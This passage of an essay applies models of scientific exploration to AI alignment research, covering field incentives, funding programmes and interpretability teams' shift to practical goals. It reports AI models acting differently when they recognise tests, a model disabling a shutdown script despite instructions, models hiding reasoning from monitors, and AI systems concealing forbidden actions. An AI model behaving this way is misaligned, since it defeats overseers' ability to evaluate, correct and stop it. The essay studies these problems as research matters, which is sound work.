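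Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero found in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024) that accurate data can make a group less likely to discover the best option, even though funders often provide better data to help researchers. The title refers to a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Suppose four researchers can choose among five projects. They know that three are worth 10, one is worth 60 and one is worth 100, but not which is which. They choose twice, and everybody sees the results of the first round before the second. If they pick at random, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one finds the best project in the first round.

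Now suppose somebody publishes data showing which project is worth 60. The other four are worth 32.5 on average, so testing one of them means giving up an average of 27.5 in the first round. The chance of finding the best project in time for the second round doesn't make up for that, so all four researchers choose the known project twice and earn 480 between them. If each had tested a different unknown project, one of them would have found the best, and the group would have earned 130 in the first round and 400 in the second, a total of 530.

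Each researcher would like the others to do the testing. They already know what needs testing but lack a reason to do it themselves, so a coordinator who knows no more than they do could improve the result by assigning each of them a different project. Polanyi's argument that a director can do no more than one person can think of is therefore a weaker objection here.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment by telling some participants the true value of one project. When that project was attractive but not the best, individual earnings were 17 percent lower than with no data, and groups were 54 percent less likely to discover the best project. They also found suggestive evidence from genetics that data on moderately promising targets delayed more valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years.

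Data don't always do this. In the example, learning that one project was worth only 10 would have helped, because everybody could have avoided it. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to a tempting known option, since the researchers controlled what participants knew. The genetics result is less certain, because scientists may also have had other reasons for choosing those targets. A funder who pays for data on one approach might reasonably set aside some money for people who promise to work on something else.

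### When nobody has a list of approaches

Most of these models assume that researchers start with a list of options, which a preparadigmatic field may not have. Kitcher's and Strevens's models are the hardest to apply to such a field because they require researchers to know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed. Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognise a correct answer, but rival schools of electricians in 1735 would have disagreed about which of them had one.

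Weisberg and Muldoon's model is more realistic in that its scientists don't know where the hills, the more significant approaches, are. But the grid of approaches is fixed in advance, and the scientists agree on the height of any square they reach. Weisberg and Muldoon state that the community must make nearly the same judgements about what is important. Carnehl and Schneider's model has a similar problem, because it places questions at set distances along a line. An early electrical researcher couldn't have said whether conduction was close to attraction or far from it, because that depended on what electricity was.

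Alexander and colleagues also built a model that more closely resembles rival schools of thought. Each scientist accepts or rejects each of up to 96 propositions, and the value of accepting one depends on which others the scientist accepts. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep the changes that help. In some simulations, they also copy any change that has helped another scientist.

When beliefs fitted together in a simple, regular way, copying was very useful. In one set of simulations, it cut the average time needed from about 1,000 steps to about 280. When beliefs fitted together randomly, copying made no real difference to the final result, because a belief that helped one scientist might be useless or harmful to another with different beliefs. So scientists may gain a lot from seeing work from their own school, but much less from seeing work from rival schools. This supports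 Polanyi's jigsaw argument within a school and weakens it between schools. But Alexander and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape they are on.

Zollman's warning may still apply without an agreed measure of success, because an approach that everyone has abandoned produces no new evidence in its favour. A preparadigmatic field is also likely to have few researchers and weak evidence, the conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues described as making learning difficult. That is a reason to keep several schools going, but it doesn't show which ones to fund.

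None of these models explains where a new approach comes from, but Kitcher's arithmetic can at least show how much searching for one lowers the community's chance of success. If ten of the 100 researchers in the first example stop working on the two known approaches and search for a third, that chance falls by only about one percentage point, from 68.2 to 67.1 percent. If the new approach would be as good as the first, and the ten would work on it themselves once they found it, the search is worthwhile when they have more than about a one-in-seven chance of finding it.

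The loss is small because the known approaches are crowded. In a field of 20 people, where everyone should be working on the first approach, moving the same share (two people) to the search lowers the chance of success from 37.9 to 35.6 percent. If nobody else joined them afterwards, they would need about a 63 percent chance of finding an equally good approach to justify the search. The required chance would be lower if others could join, but in either case someone would have to estimate the chance of finding an approach that nobody has thought of.

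## AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers want to know how likely they are to find an approach that nobody has thought of. They disagree about whether any existing approach deserves most of the field's effort, and about whether experiments on today's AI systems are a good guide to the more capable systems they worry about. Many call the field preparadigmatic, and researchers have argued for years about whether it is and what to do about it.

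### Paradigm or engineering project

In a December 2024 post-mortem on the field, the independent researcher John Wentworth wrote that he had mostly given up hope that alignment would soon acquire a paradigm. He thought researchers had started to agree on what to work on. But he compared them to the man in the joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight, because he thought they had settled on problems where progress was easy instead of the likely bottlenecks, which could decide whether advanced AI goes well.

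Wentworth blamed this largely on selection. Newcomers who work on hard problems usually have little to show after a year or two, so they tend to run out of money, change topic or leave. Those who work on easier problems publish papers, get jobs and later train other people.

This can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 people enter, half working on hard problems and half on easier ones. After two years, 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second have results good enough to get hired, which makes 5 people on hard problems and 30 on easier ones. If the next 100 newcomers split in the same proportions as the people available to train them, about 14 will start on hard problems, and one or two of those will get jobs. Fewer than 3 percent of the second round of hires then work on hard problems, although nobody decided that those problems mattered less.

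The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth's complaint also depends on him knowing which problems are the bottlenecks, and other researchers dispute his choices. Someone studying electricity in 1735 who thought conduction was the key problem could have made the same complaint about everyone who studied attraction. He would have been right, but his colleagues would have had no good way to tell.

Wentworth had advised people in the field to put a lot of effort into explaining their "frames", their basic concepts and ways of seeing the problem, so that ideas could spread and eventually form a paradigm. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this reverses Kuhn's account. On Kwa's reading, a paradigm wins because it solves a few problems that rival schools already consider urgent. He concludes that researchers should find out what the other schools most want solved, then solve it using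 their own concepts, without needing to persuade anyone to adopt those concepts first.

Kwa's reading fits Kuhn's account of Franklin, who won electricians over by explaining a device that interested all of them. But this approach works only if the schools share a problem. Some alignment researchers think a method that works on current models will probably work on much more capable ones, while others think current success is almost no evidence of that. A result that impresses the first group may not persuade the second, and no experiment can settle the disagreement until the more capable systems exist.

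Other people in the field think Kuhn is the wrong guide and would rather study large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. They point out that alignment has a practical goal: to build very capable AI that is good for people. Researchers mostly agree on that goal but are confused about how to reach it, whereas scientists in a field like early electrical research couldn't agree on what needed explaining. A theory of AI systems may also turn out to be more like biology than physics, with a great deal of work left after everybody understands the outline.

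If they are right, alignment researchers lack a method but know the question, as the builders of the atomic bomb did. But Groves's scientists would all have recognised a working bomb, and alignment researchers may not recognise an aligned model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a long post by a team at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the result was weaker evidence of alignment than it seemed. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, they saw misaligned behaviour about 8 percent of the time.

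Both sides can cite this case. Everyone had relied on a test that measured the wrong thing, which is the sort of mistake people make before they have a paradigm. But once the researchers noticed the mistake, they had an ordinary technical problem, which they partly solved before the model's release.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He used a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows how hard alignment might be, on a scale from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to proving a famous theorem or impossible. People who think alignment is about as hard as Apollo should want a programme with a budget and a schedule. But Apollo's engineers already had most of what they needed, and people who expect alignment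 to be much harder have no reason to trust any schedule.

### Four ways of organising the work

Funders and companies have not waited for researchers to settle this. The table compares four of the arrangements they have tried.

| | Who chooses the question | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fellowships: MATS, PIBBSS and Refine** | Mentors, fellows or both | New researchers and, at Refine, new agendas | Many new researchers, but no new agendas of the kind Refine wanted |
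| **OpenAI's Superalignment team** | The team's leaders | A solution within four years | OpenAI broke up the team after ten months |
| **ARIA's Safeguarded AI** | A programme director | AI with mathematical safety guarantees | Still under way, with a changed plan |
| **The Alignment Project** | A government institute lists problems and applicants propose projects | Grants of up to £1 million | First projects chosen in 2026 |

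MATS, the largest of the three fellowships, places newcomers with established researchers for about three months. Most work within a mentor's agenda, so MATS tests the mentors' research taste more than the newcomers'. In a 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, 78 percent of respondents were still working on alignment, but fewer than half of the alumni responded. PIBBSS instead recruits people trained in subjects such as biology, economics or philosophy and asks them to apply that training to AI. Biomedicine offers a mildly encouraging precedent for this approach, since the newcomers who revived subfields after an eminent scientist's death also brought ideas from outside those subfields.

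Refine came closest to funding untested people to choose their own questions. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, a London start-up, where he gave a handful of newcomers three months to develop original research agendas. Shimi concluded that it had failed at this, and Conjecture did not run it again. But three months is a short time. Howard Hughes investigators, already among the best biologists in the United States, took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers.

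OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then have it do much of the remaining work.

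The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019, labelled the training data for GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed much better than its supervisor, though not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. This was a sensible way to make a distant problem measurable, but researchers disagree about whether it resembles people supervising a superhuman AI closely enough to be informative.

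Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. OpenAI had spread its pledge over four years, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the company was keeping it.

The team's end is better evidence that unenforceable promises are unreliable than that grand plans fail, although people sometimes cite it for the latter. Leike had a mission and a deadline, but unlike Groves, who could move money and people himself, he had to ask for resources that other parts of the company wanted. Under Manso's theory, a funder must commit in advance to supporting work that may look bad for a while, and keep that commitment, which is very hard for a company in a commercial race.

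The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency modelled on DARPA, began under programme director David Dalrymple. He had a specific plan, in which an AI "gatekeeper" would compare another AI's proposed actions with a mathematical model of the world and prove that the risk was acceptably low. A computer can check such a proof, so the programme has a clearer test of success than most alignment research. But the proof's value depends on the model of the world and the definition of harm, and people can disagree about both.

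Dalrymple divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. He originally planned to give £18 million to one organisation for the machine learning, but ARIA reportedly dropped that award in late 2025 because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly. An ordinary grant-making panel would have had trouble changing course like that. This flexibility is the main advantage of having a programme manager, though the whole programme still depends on one person's original idea.

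The Alignment Project began in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs it with money or computing power from partners including Anthropic and Amazon. The institute published a list of open problems and invited applications from specialists in fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, including people who had never worked on AI. The project belongs in the same cell as the Gates Foundation in the grid that separates who sets the mission from who controls the work. By early 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to about £27 million, and the institute had picked about 60 projects.

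It is too early to judge the projects' results. The design is a sensible way to make it easier for scientists to change topics, since a complexity theorist who sees an alignment problem stated as complexity theory has less to learn and less to give up. But somebody has to translate the problem first, and if the translation leaves out the hard part, 60 good projects could solve only neighbouring problems.

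### Why two interpretability teams narrowed their aims

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. The most ambitious of them wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, describing every component and how the components combine to produce behaviour. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field, told Wiblin in an interview for the podcast that the goal of complete reverse-engineering was probably dead.

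Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had changed direction. Nanda gave three reasons in his summary of the announcement (2025). AI models had become capable enough for researchers to study questions previously out of reach. Progress on complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both in his team and elsewhere. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models carrying out long tasks in complicated settings.

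The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows what had gone wrong. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each item would correspond to a concept people could understand. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the original activity with a given number of items.

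The autoencoders' accuracy improved. Perfect accuracy would have been very valuable, but the team could not say how much a smaller error was worth. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had the same problem when it set targets for the number of rules a machine could apply per second. The team learned much more when it tried to use the autoencoders. For example, it had predicted that they would help build detectors that worked better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

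The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task" that researchers can measure today, where success would make them believe they had come closer to the real goal. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. Kwa welcomed this approach in a comment on the post because he thinks a field shows that it has a paradigm by solving such problems.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly thinks "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score and still miss real deception. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal. That takes judgement, so researchers who measure progress with proxy tasks still need research taste.

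The team also tells people to try easy methods first. In one experiment, researchers gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning rather than examining its internal activity, which could have taken months. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it to prioritise shutdown, it always complied.

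Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. It had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now focusing on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Some of the reasons were new dangers. Researchers had relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could work out why. Lindsey also acknowledged that fully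 explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text were working well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring, though not reliably enough to be the main defence.

Nelson predicted that free scientists would mostly leave failing projects on their own, and both teams did so without an outside funder forcing them, although the DeepMind team thinks it should have noticed the problem with autoencoders sooner. Their reasons for changing don't apply equally to everyone. Both teams work for companies that keep releasing new models and need to know what is wrong with each one. A university group has no release date to meet and usually can't examine the internals of the newest models, so it may have better reasons to continue the long-term work.

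### The case for open-ended work

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the DeepMind team's whole way of reasoning. He argued that people who choose projects by tracing how the results will make AI safer are unlikely to make important scientific discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo thought much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence and feared that younger researchers would give up without ever learning that it was possible to try.

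Newton and Darwin are famous successes, so they are no better evidence than Flexner's examples. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can greatly reduce the risk from AI. A further reply questioned the value of curiosity, arguing that curious people built the AI systems everyone is now worried about.

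The DeepMind team accepted part of Ngo's case. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think some researchers should do it. They also think too many already do, because it is the work researchers enjoy most. Their rule for exploratory projects is to set a time limit, look for a sign of progress within about two weeks, and extend the limit only once if they find no way to test the idea.

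A researcher who spends two weeks on each idea can try about 26 a year. If each has a 4 percent chance of producing something useful, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent (1 − 0.96²⁶), and the expected number is just over one. A researcher who spends six months on each of two difficult ideas, with a 10 percent chance for each, has a 19 percent chance of at least one success, and the expected number is 0.2. On these figures, the slow projects are better only if one slow success is worth more than about five quick ones. Ngo presumably thinks that a real theory of intelligence would be worth far more than that. The DeepMind team doubts that researchers can tell which slow projects have even a 10 percent chance.

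Lindsey's group complicates the argument, because it succeeded partly by ignoring this kind of rule. According to the DeepMind team, the group's researchers took an interesting question, such as what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is, and tried every technique they liked until they understood what was happening. They used measurable tasks mainly to check the answer at the end. The DeepMind team considers them unusually good at this and thinks most people shouldn't copy them. Trusting people with a record of good judgement also worked at Bell Labs, but newcomers can only build that record by working on something easier first, which is the process Wentworth complained about.

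Lindsey's team has kept doing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training since changing its aims. The narrower programme is therefore a weaker test of giving up open-ended work than it may appear.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this mixture is unstable. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and when people judge it by the same measures as methods that take fewer, they drop projects that produce understanding in favor of ones that score well. The post recommends choosing one aim. It also warns that tools that put a model's internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. The concern about measures is reasonable, but the autoencoder researchers were also trying to understand models, and without a practical test they couldn't tell whether they were succeeding.

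Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of the ambitious interpretability programme, thought its disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the community for deferring too much to a few admired people. Interpretability grew without a central director, but if Hendrycks is right, hundreds of researchers still followed the research taste of a few, much as outsiders stayed away from the subfields of eminent biologists. He had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021, which is some evidence that he was not judging only in hindsight.

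### Whether AI has research taste

OpenAI's plan to hand alignment research to an AI no longer seems far-fetched. AI can already carry out long programming tasks and prove famous theorems. Choosing which experiment to run is a different skill, and there is much less evidence about how well AI does it.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports the largest test so far. AI models generated ideas from 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in the natural, medical and social sciences, and the researchers asked each preprint's authors to rate the ideas based on their work. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how much they would favour adopting them. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than older models, which kept suggesting similar ones. But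 no model proposed, without prompting, that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

The study also tested AI as a judge. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, and giving them relevant papers or telling them to imagine being a particular scientist hardly helped. A small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 percent better than the leading models, and agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other. So AI can learn something like a scientific community's taste, at least when the community supplies thousands of examples.

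Predicting scientists' ratings of ideas is less useful for finding breakthroughs than it sounds, because the ratings record what scientists thought of the ideas, and nobody tested whether the ideas worked. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about how probable an idea was than how novel it was. NIH reviewers showed the same preferences when they told Capecchi to drop the project that later won him a Nobel Prize, so a model that predicted their scores perfectly would have rated that project poorly too.

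In alignment, whoever trains such a model must also decide whose ratings to use. If Ngo and Nanda each rated a thousand proposals, the resulting models' ratings would probably differ in many of the same ways as theirs. Evans found that AI did worst in fields with several competing viewpoints and changing theories. The examples came from social science, but the description fits alignment fairly well.

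Scientists' use of AI follows a similar division. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists looking for a general direction often asked the AI to propose one, but those developing a specific research question usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. These requests show what the scientists wanted from the AI, and they may have underestimated its abilities.

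Researchers may also use AI on the wrong problems. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a report by the Anthropic Institute on 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Scientists used Claude most for work it already did well and less for the problems they called hardest. This is sensible for any one scientist, but in alignment it could speed up the drift Wentworth described, because the problems with clear measurements are also the easiest to give to AI.

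### More ideas than anyone can test

Ideas that are easy to generate are valuable only if somebody can find the good ones. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Forty-four percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research.

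Checking the AI's work also takes time. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saved seven hours. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

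Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month, and one idea in ten is right. AI then raises the number of new ideas from 10 a month to 40, with the same average quality. If the laboratory picks at random, it still makes one discovery a month and adds 30 ideas to the backlog. If its researchers can pick a top 10 that contains half of the right ideas, it makes two. With perfect judgement, it would make four. Before AI, when the laboratory could test every idea, better judgement would not have led to more discoveries. So research taste becomes more valuable as ideas become easier to generate, as long as testing remains slow.

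Codreanu was optimistic that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters, and an easy test of a minor idea will often compete with an expensive test of a major one. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most said it had made research in their field more ambitious.

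Some alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can run their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow. But a quick experiment helps only if people agree on what it tests. Sonnet 4.5's score of zero on its alignment tests was quick to obtain, but it took longer to work out that zero was the wrong number.

### Whether short timelines favour coordination

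One reason the DeepMind team gave for its more practical approach was that AI as capable as people might arrive soon (short timelines). Many people also conclude from short timelines that the field needs a leader and a plan. That is a separate claim, because a group can work on short-term problems without a leader, and a leader can fund long-term research.

Having less time makes exploration less attractive. In the earlier example based on Manso's theory, a new method is worth trying when its chance of being good is above 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of rounds left. If researchers have 18 months and each round takes six, they have three rounds and should try methods with more than a one-in-four chance of being good.

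AI might shorten the rounds as well as the time available. If a round takes six weeks, the same 18 months contain 13 of them, and a method with a one-in-fourteen chance becomes worth trying. Short timelines would then be a much weaker reason to stop exploring. But AI would have to speed up the whole round, including the part where people work out what the result means. Codreanu and colleagues found that the later stages are the bottleneck for scientists.

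The argument for coordination has more to do with duplication and delay. When delay would do serious harm, it makes sense to try several approaches at once, as Groves did, but someone has to make sure the approaches are different. Independent groups may fail to do this. For instance, if most of them plan to leave much of the research to AI, they all depend on being able to tell good AI research from bad, and adding more groups like them won't help if they can't. A funder who noticed this could pay a few groups to work on approaches that don't depend on that ability.

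A single agenda would be riskier. The Manhattan Project's leaders could drop the plutonium gun design because everyone accepted the measurements showing it would not work. Alignment researchers have few results so far that would make every school abandon a plan. With little time left, a director who chose the wrong question might find out too late, and the people who could have corrected the mistake would have spent those months working on the director's agenda.

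Sharing information about projects is a form of coordination that carries much less of this risk. The field has long lacked a reliable record of who is working on what, and of which projects people have abandoned and why. Volunteers have compiled long lists of research agendas, but these soon go out of date. Keeping such a list current would cost very little compared with the research it describes. It would be particularly useful for recording failures like the sparse autoencoder work, which other teams could otherwise spend another year repeating.
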